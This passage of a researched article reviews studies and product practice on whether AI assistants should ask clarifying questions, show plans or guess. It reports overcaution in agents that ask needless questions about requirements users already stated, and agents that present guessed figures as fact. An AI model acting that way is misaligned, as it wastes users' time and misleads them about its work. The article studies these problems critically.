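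The answers also fit people's tastes better when the assistant asked questions first. Each scenario had three open choices with two options each. Without questions, the assistant made all three choices at random, so it had a one-in-eight chance of matching a person who cared about all three. With two questions answered, the chance was one in two. Some of the extra satisfaction presumably came from the better fit and some from being asked, but the experiment can't separate the two.

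Zheng and colleagues had also planted a mistake in two of every three answers. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it, followed that preference, and then recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | Assistant answered at once | Assistant asked first |
|---|---|---|
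| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Being asked questions made people check less and more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. It didn't make them much better or worse at telling good answers from bad, since the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 22 points without questions and 24 with them.

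The effect was strongest when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of answers with such mistakes, compared with 43% of answers with other mistakes. A manager who has told the assistant that the board needs to make a decision may likewise feel that the purpose of the slides is settled, and skim the page where the assistant got the budget wrong.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a question is useful. Zheng and colleagues' participants liked the assistant more when it asked questions, but they let more mistakes through. A company that wanted quick acceptance and happy customers could have good reasons to make its assistant ask more questions, including some that do little to improve the work.

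### Questions that people don't notice

An assistant can also answer first and put its questions in the reply, as several of Anthropic's system prompts recommend. The user doesn't have to wait, but may overlook the questions. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a health assistant did this, and only one of ten participants directly answered its questions. Some hadn't noticed them in the long replies, others didn't realise that answering would improve later replies, and one thought they were rhetorical.

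Preferences in this study depended on what people needed. Those who liked the assistant that sought more context said it led them to more relevant results. Those who preferred the ordinary assistant mostly said they didn't need to narrow anything down and its answers were already comprehensive. With 11 participants, the study can't show how common either view is, but both are sensible. Someone who wants an overview of migraine treatments has less use for a clarifying question than someone choosing between two specific treatments.

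### Showing people what the agent decided

An agent that works for several minutes makes many choices its user never specified. Two 2026 studies tested software that points out these choices without stopping the agent.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, built Sidecar, a side panel that follows an agent's work and lists decisions the user might want to review. If somebody asks for a tool to organise a shared dinner, for example, Sidecar might flag that the agent made up a formula for the number of dishes. It also suggests ideas to explore and has its own chat. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested it with 16 employees of a large technology company. Each did two 15-minute tasks, one with Sidecar and one without, making either short videos or small web tools.

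With Sidecar, people reported considering more alternatives that they wouldn't have thought of themselves (a median of 6 out of 7, against 4) and feeling more involved in the agent's work (5 against 3.5). They also found the work much more demanding (5 against 2.5). The agent took no longer, and people spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35%. Six participants discovered a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working, early enough to act on it.

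Pu, Cai and colleagues didn't measure whether people deferred less to the agent or whether the finished videos and tools were better. Sidecar also combines several features, so the list of decisions may not explain all of the results. People opened 40% of the 112 items Sidecar offered, and five of the 16 people said novelty was part of the appeal.

One participant, a designer with no background in programming, complained that the list included several notes about an algorithm her tool used. The notes described real gaps in her request, but she had been happy to leave those details to the agent. She wanted to know where it had got the font and spacing.

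The other study did measure deference. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) recruited 48 people with some statistical training, mostly through the University of Washington. Participants first estimated the answer to a research question, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs. They then saw an AI agent's analysis of the data and estimated again. Reasonable analysts can get opposite results from these data by making different choices. Each participant saw a single analysis for one question, and three or nine alternatives for another.

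The researchers measured deference with a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

Somebody who first estimates 0, sees a result of 10 and settles on 4 has given that result a weight of 0.4. Showing the alternatives reduced the weight people gave to an extreme result by 0.28 on average, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. People spent 138 seconds longer on the analysis when they saw the alternatives and reported more mental effort, yet two-thirds preferred that version.

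Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made the benefit easier to find by always choosing an extreme result for the single analysis. A moderate result would have misled people less, so there would have been less to correct. Still, people rarely questioned the agent's choices unprompted. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative to the agent's choice of variables or statistical model.

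This is a problem for the view that users can simply correct an attempt. They can correct a choice only if they know the agent made one, and most of these participants didn't think of the alternatives, even though they had more relevant training than the average user. Nine alternatives also seemed to work little better than three, which suggests that an agent could disclose only a few important choices.

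### When people dislike what helps them

Sometimes people give low ratings to the designs that help them most. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which Zheng and colleagues cite for this point, reports the best-known example. In the study, 199 people made decisions about food with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the system's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others first had to make their own choice, wait, or click to see the suggestion.

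These small obstacles made people less likely to follow bad advice. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than those who don't.

If a company had chosen between these designs by asking users which they liked, it would have picked one that left users more exposed to the system's mistakes, even with good intentions. This doesn't mean the company should have ignored the ratings. The annoyance was real, and for a decision about lunch it may well have outweighed the benefit.

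Buçinca and colleagues' obstacles made people think about whether the AI system was right, while a clarifying question asks what the user wants. This difference may explain why Zheng and colleagues found nearly the reverse of Buçinca's result, with people enjoying the questions and checking less. An assistant could try to get both benefits by asking about the user's goal at the start and, when it delivers the work, pointing to one requirement the user should check.

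### The case for "positive friction"

In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) argue that assistants should sometimes slow a conversation down on purpose. They call this "positive friction", which includes asking questions, revealing assumptions, pausing, and restating or adding details. When a conversation runs smoothly, they reason, people don't see the guesses an assistant has made and may rely on the result too readily. Slowing down gives both sides a chance to notice misunderstandings.

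İnan and colleagues instructed AI models to use three kinds of friction and tested them on two sets of tasks. One involved booking hotels, restaurants and the like, and the other simulated household chores in text. Their study is one of the few to directly compare asking, stating assumptions and acting silently.

| What the assistant added | Bookings completed | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
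| Nothing | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Stated its assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Asked questions | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Spelled out details | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

Questions helped in both settings. They cut the physical actions needed for a household task from 19.9 to 6.1, because the assistant spent less time searching for things. Stating assumptions helped slightly at most, and the small gains could be due to chance. Using all three kinds of friction worked best for bookings but worse than using none for household tasks. İnan and colleagues suspect the assistant used up its limited number of steps on talking.

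However, the users in these experiments were simulated by GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't get bored or annoyed. The only people involved were ten engineering students, who labelled and wrote lines of dialogue. According to the paper's opening figure, friction increases user satisfaction, but the experiments show only that models *predicted* satisfaction scores more accurately for conversations that contained some kinds of friction.

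Friction didn't lengthen the booking conversations, which averaged 4.8 turns without it and between 4.5 and 4.8 with it. So the results are decent evidence that an assistant does better when it exchanges more of the right information, but little evidence on whether slowing people down is good for them. İnan and colleagues warn that too much friction would frustrate people and drive them away.

### Approving without reading

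Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate is consistent with OpenAI's worry that people who see too many prompts learn to approve everything, but it doesn't prove that they have stopped reading them.

Suppose users reject only the unwanted actions when they read the prompts, and approve everything when they don't. A 93% approval rate then means that they read every prompt if 7% of the agent's proposed actions are unwanted, 70% of prompts if 10% are unwanted, and fewer than a quarter if 30% are unwanted. To tell these cases apart, a company would need to find out how many of the approved actions users later regretted, or add a few harmless prompts that anyone paying attention would refuse.

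The same assumptions show how extra prompts can reduce what an agent learns. Suppose an agent takes ten risky actions in a day, one of which is a mistake, and the user has the patience to read ten prompts. If the agent asks only about the risky actions, the user catches the mistake. If it also asks about 90 harmless ones, and the user reads ten of the 100 prompts at random, the chance of catching the mistake falls to 10%, which makes the agent much less safe. The extra prompts also give users a reasonable motive for switching prompts off, as many experienced Claude Code users do.

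People may also answer a clarifying question without much thought if it comes with a menu of answers. Zamani and colleagues compared Bing questions that differed only in the order of two neighbouring answers. In menus of three, an answer got a higher click rate when it was further left in 56% to 58% of comparisons, a modest bias given that no bias would produce about half. In menus of five, position made little consistent difference. If an agent always lists its own guess first, users may therefore choose it slightly more often just because of its position.

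### What ratings, choices and outcomes reveal

A rating mostly reflects how the exchange felt at the time, and few people give one. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) examined Asta, a set of research tools from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that a self-selected group of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of its reports. Users also cannot give a thumbs-down to a question that the assistant never asked. If people who dislike interruptions are quicker to complain than people who would have welcomed a question, the ratings will understate the demand for questions.

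Choices are better evidence because people spend their own time on them. The Bing clicks show that people will use a specific question when they can easily ignore it, and the Washington study shows that many will do extra work to see the alternatives. But people choose based on what they can see. In *MIMICS* (2020), a collection of Bing data, questions with three possible answers drew slightly more clicks than the rest, although human judges rated their sets of answers lowest for quality.

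Later outcomes, such as whether people return, are closest to what users care about but the hardest to collect. Asta's users returned after 62.3% of the reports that a model judged good and 54.7% of those it judged poor. The 7.6-point gap suggests that quality affects whether people return, but that many other factors do too.

For a short task with an obvious result, these three measures will usually agree. If an assistant makes a party invitation too formal, the user sees this at once, dislikes it and asks for another version, so the companies are probably right to have the assistant try first. Their case is weaker when the user can't easily judge the work or won't discover a mistake until later. The person who accepts the smart lock, for example, is satisfied that afternoon but has committed to a two-week wait.

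The user's experience also matters. An expert can look at an attempt, see what the assistant assumed and correct it in a sentence. A novice may like the same attempt more but learn less from it. Novices are also more likely to struggle with technical questions, so to help them, an assistant has to put the choice in terms of something they care about, such as the cost, the deadline or how the result will look.

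## Can an assistant learn what users want with fewer questions?

An assistant can often get an answer with less friction than stopping to question the user would cause. A company could then reduce friction without making its assistant worse at finding out what people want. The main ways are to look up facts, remember earlier work, offer answers to click, show a plan, and deliver a draft that is easy to change.

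### Looking things up and remembering

Early versions of Claude Code relied on separate software to search the user's project and give Claude the relevant pieces. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the company instead gave Claude search tools to find what it needed by following references from file to file. Cursor, which sells a rival coding tool, made a similar change. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor has dropped most of the background it used to supply at the start and now lets the model fetch it during the work.

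Looking up an answer requires little of the user beyond a short wait, but agents don't always use the information they have. In one task from *EA-Bench* (2026), a file listed a credit against a bill as "currently effective", and OpenAI's Astra still asked whether the credit had been applied or was pending. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate websites for simulated users and sorted the 609 questions they asked. Only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one already stated and 23% concerned no requirement at all. Some of the 53% were probably welcome, because some users had asked to review the action first. Still, these agents could have learned just as much with far fewer questions.

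The user can also be the wrong person to ask. In another *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked four simulated users which year they meant. All four answered 2025 or 2026, but the website's data were for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent should have checked the site before asking.

An assistant with memory can also look up what the user has done before. If the manager's last six board decks were all quarterly reviews, the assistant has good reason to expect another, but it will be confidently wrong the first time the manager wants to propose a hiring freeze. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests for this by separating missing details that an agent can infer from the user's history from those only the user can supply. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) checks whether an agent remembers how a user likes to be asked, for example one question at a time, or whether the user would rather it picked a sensible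 default. Users give up some privacy in return, since the company has to keep records of what they did.

### Answers to click

Anthropic built a question panel for Claude Code because typing replies to Claude's questions seemed to take too long. According to Anthropic, the first attempt put the questions next to a plan, which confused Claude because the answers might contradict the plan. The second had Claude write questions in a special text format, but Claude added sentences and dropped options. The third gave Claude a tool that displays the questions and pauses the work until the user answers. Claude can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options.

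Glean, an assistant for searching and working with company data, has a similar panel. Glean's *Clarifying questions* describes one to three questions with clickable answers, a box for a different answer and a Skip button. If somebody requests a customer presentation, Glean might ask about the main narrative and the audience. It doesn't do this for factual questions or searches. In line with the rule for asking, the company reasons that a poor chat answer takes seconds to fix, while a presentation built on a wrong assumption takes minutes to redo.

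Both panels suggest that the market does more than remove questions. The two companies kept the questions and tried to reduce the friction of answering them. But both products do long jobs in which customers are likely to notice rework, so they are weaker evidence about free chat assistants. Glean says its questions improve the output and give better results on the first try, but publishes no figures, and Anthropic says only that its tool worked well.

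Participants in Zou and colleagues' study needed seven seconds for each simple question, so a few clicks might take 20 seconds. The main danger is a menu that lacks the right answer. A manager offered "quarterly review", "budget update" or "strategy overview" may click the nearest one and never mention the hiring freeze. Anthropic warns developers that Claude's options won't always cover what users want, and advises them to add an "Other" choice. The panel that shows these options also isn't available to subagents, which handle parts of a job for Claude, so the user may never be asked about a gap that only a subagent notices.

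### Plans and drafts

Several coding agents offer a plan mode for longer jobs. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes Google's version, in which the agent can read the user's files but not change them. The agent asks about the user's goals and then proposes a strategy for review. OpenAI's *Best practices* calls the equivalent mode in its coding agent, Codex, the easiest and most effective option for most users.

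OpenAI's instructions on when Codex should ask questions vary a lot by mode. For planning, *plan prompt (#9975)* tells the agent to "ask a lot, but never ask trivia". It should look up the facts it can discover and ask early about preferences and trade-offs. The same update dropped a suggestion to send questions in batches of four to ten, and limited questions to those about important assumptions, decisions that would materially change the plan, and facts the agent can't find. For carrying out well-specified tasks, *Collaboration Style* (2026) tells Codex to ask nothing, make a sensible assumption and state it in the final message. This division is reasonable as long as users recognise when their request is too vague for the second mode.

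Some developers do without plan modes. Ronacher (2025), a programmer who doesn't use one, noted that the coding agent Amp was removing its own.

Users need time to read a plan, and they may skim a long one. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), by staff member Thariq Shihipar, suggests having Claude put the decisions the user is most likely to change at the top and the mechanical work at the bottom. The scope of autonomy in OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose. But Shihipar warns that planning isn't always enough, because some gaps only appear well into the work. In those cases, he tells Claude to take the conservative option, record the departure from the plan and keep going.

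An agent can also skip the plan and deliver a draft with its assumptions listed. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that flag their assumptions from agents that treat a guess as fact. Without a flag, a user could mistake a made-up budget figure on a slide for a real one.

Drafts don't help an assistant learn what users want if nobody checks them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports Cursor data in which the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual check rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Those developers may be right to trust newer models to write working code, but that code can still implement the wrong feature.

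### Asking only when the answer should help

An assistant can also ask fewer questions by choosing them better. Deng and colleagues use a small model, which they call a clarifier, to help a separate agent with customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's result, then either writes a question for the user or signals that none is needed.

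In theory, the clarifier should hold a probability for every goal G the user might have. Entropy measures how uncertain those beliefs are:

H(G) = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

If the board slides have a 70% chance of being a review and a 30% chance of proposing a hiring freeze, the entropy is 0.88 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. That gain is 0.88 bits if the answer always reveals the purpose of the slides, and zero if it always leaves the odds at 70 to 30.

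Real goals vary too much to list every version, so Deng and colleagues pair each training task with a written statement of the user's true goal. The reward is the average increase in the log probability of each token in that statement when the model is given the question and the answer. Li and colleagues' information-gain reward works in much the same way, but uses the correct answer in place of the user's goal.

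Asking nothing scores zero and a distracting question can score below zero, so the clarifier learns to ask when the expected score is positive. After about 200 training steps, the average reward was 0.15, meaning a typical exchange made each token of the true goal about 16% more probable. Once trained, the clarifier follows this learned pattern without calculating scores.

These are the averages for five different agents:

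| Who asks the questions | Tasks completed | Questions per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 | 24.6 |
| An untrained model with 8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| The trained clarifier, with 1.7 billion parameters | 27.3% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The gain was modest, at 5.4 percentage points on only 50 airline tasks and 1.4 points on 115 shop tasks. The agents also failed mostly for reasons other than missing information. The agent whose success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8% with the clarifier's help completed only 18.0% of tasks when it had the user's full intent.

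The clarifier therefore gave that agent nearly all the available improvement while asking 1.3 questions per task. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model almost 400 times as large, did about as well in the clarifier's place (18.1%) but asked 3.9 questions. This is good evidence that an assistant can ask a third as many questions and learn about as much. Allowing more questions increased success up to a point, after which it levelled off or fell.

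The method has two weaknesses outside the laboratory. Training needs a written record of what each user really wanted, which companies rarely have. The score also gives every part of the goal the same weight, so learning the colour of the gift wrap can raise the score as much as learning the delivery address.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the next step

An agent may have low confidence because the request is vague or because the work is hard, but only a vague request is a reason to question the user. The agent that asked Theo Browne to choose between two internal file names was unsure how to proceed, and he couldn't help with that.

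Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two scores at every step, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score runs from 0 (only one correct reading) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing), and the agent must ask for clarification if it is 0.5 or higher. The method needs no training, only a longer prompt.

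Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which he had made vague by removing details. When a model asked a question about a vague task, it received the full request. The F1 score combines recall and precision as in HiL-Bench, but counts vague tasks instead of gaps. The figures are averages across five models.

| | Agent reports one confidence score | Agent reports both numbers |
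|---|---|---|
| F1, household tasks | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| F1, shopping tasks | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Household tasks completed | 41% | 37% |
| Shopping tasks completed | 10% | 10% |

An agent that asked about every task would score an F1 of 0.67, because half the tasks were vague, so the improvement in F1 is less impressive than it looks. Separating the two kinds of doubt made the models ask more, but on average they were still poor at telling vague requests from clear ones. The models differed widely. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 identified only 48% of the vague requests but rarely asked about a clear one. DeepSeek-v3.2 identified 93%, but about two in five of its questions were unnecessary.

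Better detection didn't lead to more completed tasks. Across all five of Matsnev's test sets, including three with no deliberate gaps, the success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. The drop could be chance, but Matsnev also found failed runs in which the agent used most of its reasoning on whether the request was vague and little on the task. He concludes that developers should train models to separate the two kinds of doubt instead of relying on a prompt.

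### What guessing does to unusual users

Even a perfect guesser would serve some people badly. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) describe a user who leaves out weak preferences because stating them isn't worth the effort. The system fills the gaps with whatever similar people usually want. The user may sensibly accept the result, since getting a good-enough email in ten seconds can be better than getting a perfect one in ten minutes.

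In their model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. A share α belongs to the first group, and each preference has a probability p of departing from the group's usual answer. The system knows α and p but not which group the user is in. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, getting B of them wrong. The user's benefit is:

U = n − k − B

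So answering a question costs the user exactly as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose a travel assistant has six choices to make, 90% of its users want museums and the rest want restaurants, and everyone's preferences match their group's (p = 0). If the assistant plans museums for everyone, the average benefit is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A single question would reveal the user's group and give everyone a benefit of 5. The assistant does better on average by not asking, but the 10% who want restaurants get all six choices wrong.

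The main result is that a system maximising average benefit will often ask one question or none, leaving people with minority tastes worse off. This can happen without a commercial motive, because a company that sincerely maximised average satisfaction would also leave the question out, and an A/B test would support that decision.

Giving more weight to the worst-off users changes the best number of questions, but doesn't always raise it. In the model, as that weight grows, the best number can rise at first and then fall to zero, because questions burden users too and some users will have unusual tastes whatever the system learns. With real data, the best number rose. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and counted each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions gave the best average result. With a strong aversion to inequality the best number was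 nine, and with a stronger one it was all ten. One or two questions did no better than none, because their answers revealed too little about the other preferences.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that real tastes don't fall neatly into two groups, that a real assistant won't know their distribution, and that some people find questions more tiresome than others do. They also assume in their model that users know the answers.

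### Preferences that don't exist yet

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, reject that last assumption. They argue that people often approach an assistant before they have worked out what they want, and the assistant treats the prompt as a finished specification. In one example, an applicant asks for a draft of a personal statement when they need help finding a story to tell. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and it floods the room.

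They describe three ways this goes wrong. The assistant may finish the work before the user has formed a view, so the user has to untangle it afterwards. The user may leave satisfied with something that doesn't serve their longer-term goal, like a burnt-out worker who gets a list of productivity tips. Or every later version may stay close to the first draft. This third problem counts against the advice to deliver a draft and let the user correct it.

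Jo and colleagues partly blame training that rewards a complete answer to a single prompt. They also blame the product's design, because a single text box encourages quick requests, and under a subscription each further prompt feels free, so people send another instead of thinking. They didn't measure how often any of this happens, so it is more an argument than a finding. It also raises the question of who decides what a user needs, since a student who asks for the answers to a problem set may already understand the material and just want to finish.

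Lookup and memory can't recover a preference that hasn't formed. Jo and colleagues accept that personalisation works for stable habits, such as a liking for bullet points, but not for needs that change from task to task. Open questions can't recover an unformed preference either. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who wants an essay with a "unique" tone but, when asked, doesn't know what kind. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, they realise they want something restrained but personal.

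Kim and colleagues built simulated users who start with a broad wish, such as a poem about an animal, and can't ask for a cat until the assistant has shown or suggested something close. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to help users discover what they wanted, it mostly asked questions they couldn't answer, and the share of wishes it uncovered on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0% on the paper's adjusted scale. Given the same instruction, Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its share on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

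Training models to offer such options improved discovery by about another 10% and cut the text the models wrote by 32%. In a study with 75 crowd workers, people using the trained model were more satisfied and finished sooner. However, the simulated users never changed their minds, and the assistant could only uncover wishes they already leaned towards, whereas a real person might adopt whatever the assistant shows first.

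Offering several very different options should reduce that risk. Shihipar asks Claude for four "wildly different" designs when he can't describe what he wants, and for mock-ups with fake data before any real work begins. But when he was editing a video, he couldn't choose between several versions of the colour grading because he didn't know what good grading looked like, so he had Claude teach him about it first.

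### What a company could measure instead of speed

A company could count all the user's time instead of only the time to a finished result. In the board slides example, the manager spends an average of 12 minutes on rework if the assistant guesses, but 3.2 minutes in total if it asks (2 on the question and 1.2 on fixing decks that are still wrong). The assistant that asks delivers later but takes up about a quarter as much of the manager's time.

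Jo and colleagues suggest measuring "revision burden", such as how often people edit a prompt or start again. They also propose measuring how closely the final version resembles the assistant's first suggestion, to detect anchoring. A company could also count reversals, such as restored files and cancelled bookings, and check whether the result is still in use a week later. That last measure suits software better than slides, which the manager may use only once. For slides, the company could compare the deck the assistant delivered with the one the manager presented.

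Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses in A/B tests. The "Keep Rate" is the share of an agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting in an error message counts as a bad one. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising long sessions made almost no difference to quality, so Cursor dropped it.

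Code can survive because it is right or because nobody has looked at it, which becomes more likely as developers stop checking. Developers may also remove code for reasons other than the agent having misunderstood the request. *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (2026) summarises a study of 110,000 proposed changes to open-source projects, in which lines written by people survived at roughly twice the rate of lines written by agents. Bugs, poor style or a habit of giving agents throwaway work could all contribute to the difference.

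Heule and Katz don't mention using Keep Rate to judge clarifying questions, but the experiment would be simple. Cursor could randomly have the agent ask in half of borderline cases and guess in the other half. It could then compare how much of the code survived, how much time users spent and how many gave up when they saw the question.
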